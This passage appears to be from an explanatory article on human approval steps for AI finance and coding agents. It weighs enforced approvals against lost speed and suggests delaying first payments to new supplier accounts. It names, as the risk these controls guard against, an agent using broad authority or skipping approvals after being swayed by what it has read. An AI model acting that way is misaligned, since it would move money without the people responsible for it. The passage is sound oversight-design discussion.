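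### Fixed approval steps and speed

Finance officers have good reason to want approval steps that an agent can't skip. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the greatest risk from a finance agent is its authority rather than invented facts, because one agent can hold powers that companies normally keep separate. An approval step enforced outside the model keeps at least one of those powers with a person, whatever the agent has read.

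Human approval delays work. A coding agent that stops every few minutes for approval is much less useful. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Speed matters much less in accounts payable, where most invoices can wait a few hours.

Approval is most useful where a person can find out something that the code can't, such as whether a repair took place or whether a supplier changed banks. When an invoice matches an approved order and a registered account, a person has already agreed to the payee and the price, so a second approval adds little. Salesforce's confirmation step for agents' emails is useful only if the reviewer can tell whether the recipient should have the contents.

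Faster payments make the remaining decisions more important. PYMNTS's *CFOs Face Pressure to ‘Slow Down to Speed Up’ Payments* notes that suppliers now expect cash within seconds, which lets fraudsters take money just as quickly. An instant euro transfer normally arrives within ten seconds and is hard to recover. The manufacturer could pay established suppliers instantly but hold the first payment to any new account for a day to give staff time to make the call.
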